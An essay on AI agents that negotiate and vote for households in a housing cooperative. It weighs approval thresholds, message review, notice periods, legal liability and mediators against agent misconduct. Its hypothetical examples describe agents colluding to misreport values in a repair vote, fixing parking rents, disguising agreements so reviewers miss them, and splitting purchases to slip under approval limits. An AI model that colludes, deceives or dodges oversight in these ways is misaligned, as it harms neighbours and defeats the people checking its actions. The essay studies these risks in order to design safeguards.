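Approving an agent's actions takes time that people hoped to save by using one. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can overwhelm human oversight faster than people can intervene. Someone who receives twenty routine requests a week will probably start approving them without reading closely. Requiring approval only above a spending threshold would help, but an agent could then split one large purchase into several small ones.

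Approval protects outsiders even less, because A and B may approve a high rent that benefits them both. To protect D, the cooperative would have to notify D before the deal takes effect and let D object.

The effect depends on what an objection can do. In the earlier courier example, A and the firm together gain $12 a week from renting the bay, while the noise costs three neighbours $5 each, or $15 in total. A veto would rightly stop that deal. But suppose the noise costs each neighbour only $3, or $9 in total. The deal now benefits the group, but if each neighbour demands $5 to withdraw a veto, the demands add up to more than the $12 gain and the deal still fails.

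The cooperative could instead offer the neighbours compensation for their actual losses. The courier deal would go ahead if the noise cost each neighbour $3 and stop if it cost each of them $5. But the neighbours would then have a reason to exaggerate how badly they sleep.

Requiring notice also delays deals. D can't wait a week for permission to borrow a bay on Tuesday, so a sensible rule would cover only long or expensive agreements. The notice should go to the people affected, but not necessarily to every competing owner, since competitors could use it to detect undercutting. These arguments rest on simple examples, and a trial would need to show whether people read the notices and object to the right deals.

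### The repair vote under two safeguards

The vote on the stairwell lights shows how message review and notice would work against the same scheme. The repair is worth $3 each to households A and B but would cost the other three households a total of $9. If A's and B's agents agree to report a value of $20 each, the repair goes ahead and neither household pays a Clarke tax.

Message review would stop the promise between A and B. The agents need that promise because a household that lies alone pays more in tax than the repair is worth to it. If a reviewer finds the promise before the vote and the cooperative cancels it, neither agent has a good reason to report +20.

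But the reviewer has to recognise the agreement. If the agents disguise it, or their shared supplier arranges it, the reviewer will see only two high numbers that could have been submitted honestly.

A notice period would stop the repair, even if nobody discovers the promise. Suppose the cooperative publishes the result and waits a week, during which any household can demand a majority vote. C, D and E vote against the repair and win three to two.

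This doesn't stop A and B from lying, and it can also block a good repair. If the lights really were worth $20 each to A and B, the repair would benefit the group by $31, but the same three households would still vote it down. The Clarke mechanism is designed to avoid that problem. Requiring A and B to compensate their neighbours would work better here. They would each have to pay $4.50, which is more than the repair is worth to them if they value it at $3 each, but much less if they value it at $20. As with the courier, though, C, D and E could then overstate their losses.

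### Who answers for an agreement

An ordinary parking deal between two agents will usually bind their households. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as a legal agent. French law appears to treat AI agents similarly. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) discusses the Civil Code's rules on mandates, under which one person acts for another, and notes that an AI agent isn't a person.

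A deal that exceeds the agent's authority is less straightforward. A human agent's deal can still bind the principal if the principal's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had authority. Suppose D's agent may spend up to $500 without asking but rents B's bay for two years at $33 a month, or $792 in total. B could argue that D must honour the lease if D had told the neighbours that the agent handled all parking matters. That argument would be much weaker if D had sent everybody a signed statement of the $500 limit.

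Competition law depends on whether the parties made an agreement, which, as Lee notes, makes it hard to apply to autonomous pricing agents. If the agents of A, B and C agree in messages not to rent below $38, those messages at least look like an agreement. But the households might say they neither requested it nor knew about it, and economists and lawyers are still debating who should be liable when no person intended to collude.

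If the agents reach $38 by watching one another's listings, they may not have made an agreement. The renters pay the same as they would under an agreement, but a law against agreements may not help them. A shared supplier like RealPage falls between these two cases, so the lawsuits against it matter beyond the rental market.

Competition law mainly concerns trade, so it may not cover two households that use false reports about the lights to manipulate a vote on shared repairs. The cooperative would have to rely on its own rules or on general law about fraud. Its rules could also cover harmful results that arise without an agreement, much as the penalties in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment did. But the cooperative might then punish two owners who charge the same rent for innocent reasons.

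Authorities already fine companies for collusion between people. In 2025 the European Commission fined Delivery Hero and Glovo a combined €329 million for sharing sensitive information, dividing markets and agreeing not to hire each other's staff, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. Some countries also penalise individuals. With household agents, it is less clear that the user should be penalised, because the supplier chose and trained the model and can more easily prevent the same behaviour in thousands of other homes.

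Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* that responsibility should be a property of the whole system. They propose AI moderators for routine operations and human moderators for ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. This is useful for design because five agents that each behave acceptably can still produce a bad result together. But it doesn't settle who pays when D is overcharged. D can't recover the money from the system as a whole, so a household, the supplier or the cooperative still has to be liable.

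### What Anthropic is asking law firms

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) cites two people familiar with the company's thinking who say Anthropic is consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to the summary of their account in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome, and is working on "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests.

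The company is also considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should trust other agents. One idea is a signed document setting out the user's instructions and the agent's rules, which Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares to a power of attorney. The document could settle disputes like the one over D's $500 limit, provided the other side can check it without seeing D's highest price. These are reports of early discussions rather than commitments, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

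Lawyers' rules wouldn't fully suit negotiations between neighbours. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to others, but under the official commentary, statements about what settlement a client would accept ordinarily don't count as material fact. A lawyer for D might therefore feel free to say that D won't go above $30, even if D would pay $40. Other lawyers discount such claims, but a neighbour's agent might believe them.

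According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers note in their report on the company's book-trading trial that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for clients and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. They suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. The second test matters because a general exam can't measure how well an agent understands what its own client wants.

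### Loyalty to one household or fairness to all

Most of these safeguards limit what an agent can do for its household, which raises the question of how loyal the agent should be.

The first argument for loyalty is that an agent should have its user's consent before giving up the user's money. If D's agent gives up $5 to be fair to B, it spends D's money on an idea of fairness that D may not share and that the developer may have chosen. D also can't rely on the other agents to be equally considerate. When one household has a generous agent and another has a ruthless one, the first household loses money to the second. If every household has a loyal agent, each can at least expect its agent to argue its side.

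The repair vote shows why loyalty isn't enough, since A's and B's agents serve their own households perfectly at the neighbours' expense. Loyalty also doesn't protect a neighbour who has no agent in the negotiation. The case for fairness is strongest here, because the people who lose out have no chance to bargain.

Trials can partly show how often the two duties conflict. In Anthropic's book-trading trial, half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book to do this. But Realtid reports that, among the 201 participants, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to its stronger Opus model made six times as much difference.

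People with considerate agents therefore did only slightly worse on average. The trial mixed both kinds of agent, however, so it doesn't show how people would fare if every agent were ruthless. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and Realtid reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. Both results come from bargaining, where the two sides can gain together, so they are less reassuring about votes, where some members can gain at others' expense.

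A reasonable compromise is to let an agent argue for its household but forbid it to lie, collude or accept votes from false accounts. This would prevent the scheme for the lights without requiring A's agent to decide what D deserves. It wouldn't help a household whose agent is honest but bargains badly.

A neutral mediator could consider everyone's interests, so that no agent has to serve both its household and the group. In *CoopEval*, mediators recovered 70% of the possible gain between self-interested agents, which offers some support for this approach. But those mediators followed a published plan that covered every possible case, and the players could check it in advance. Community members would have no such plan to check if a language model judged what was fair in each new dispute.

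Somebody also has to choose the mediator. If the building manager provides it, it may steer work towards the manager's preferred contractors. If the members vote on it, A, B and C could choose one that keeps parking rents at $38, although D and E object. The mediator might also be biased without anyone intending it. Lee cites a study in which language models tended to form links with models like themselves, so a mediator might favour agents that run on its own model. Researchers would need to test that directly.

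The cooperative could reduce these risks by limiting the mediator to published rules, letting the households that bear the costs vote on those rules, and allowing anyone to appeal to a person. It could also change suppliers from time to time, as organisations rotate officials who might become too close to the people they oversee. With each change, it would lose some of what the old mediator had learned about the members, including who tends to exaggerate.
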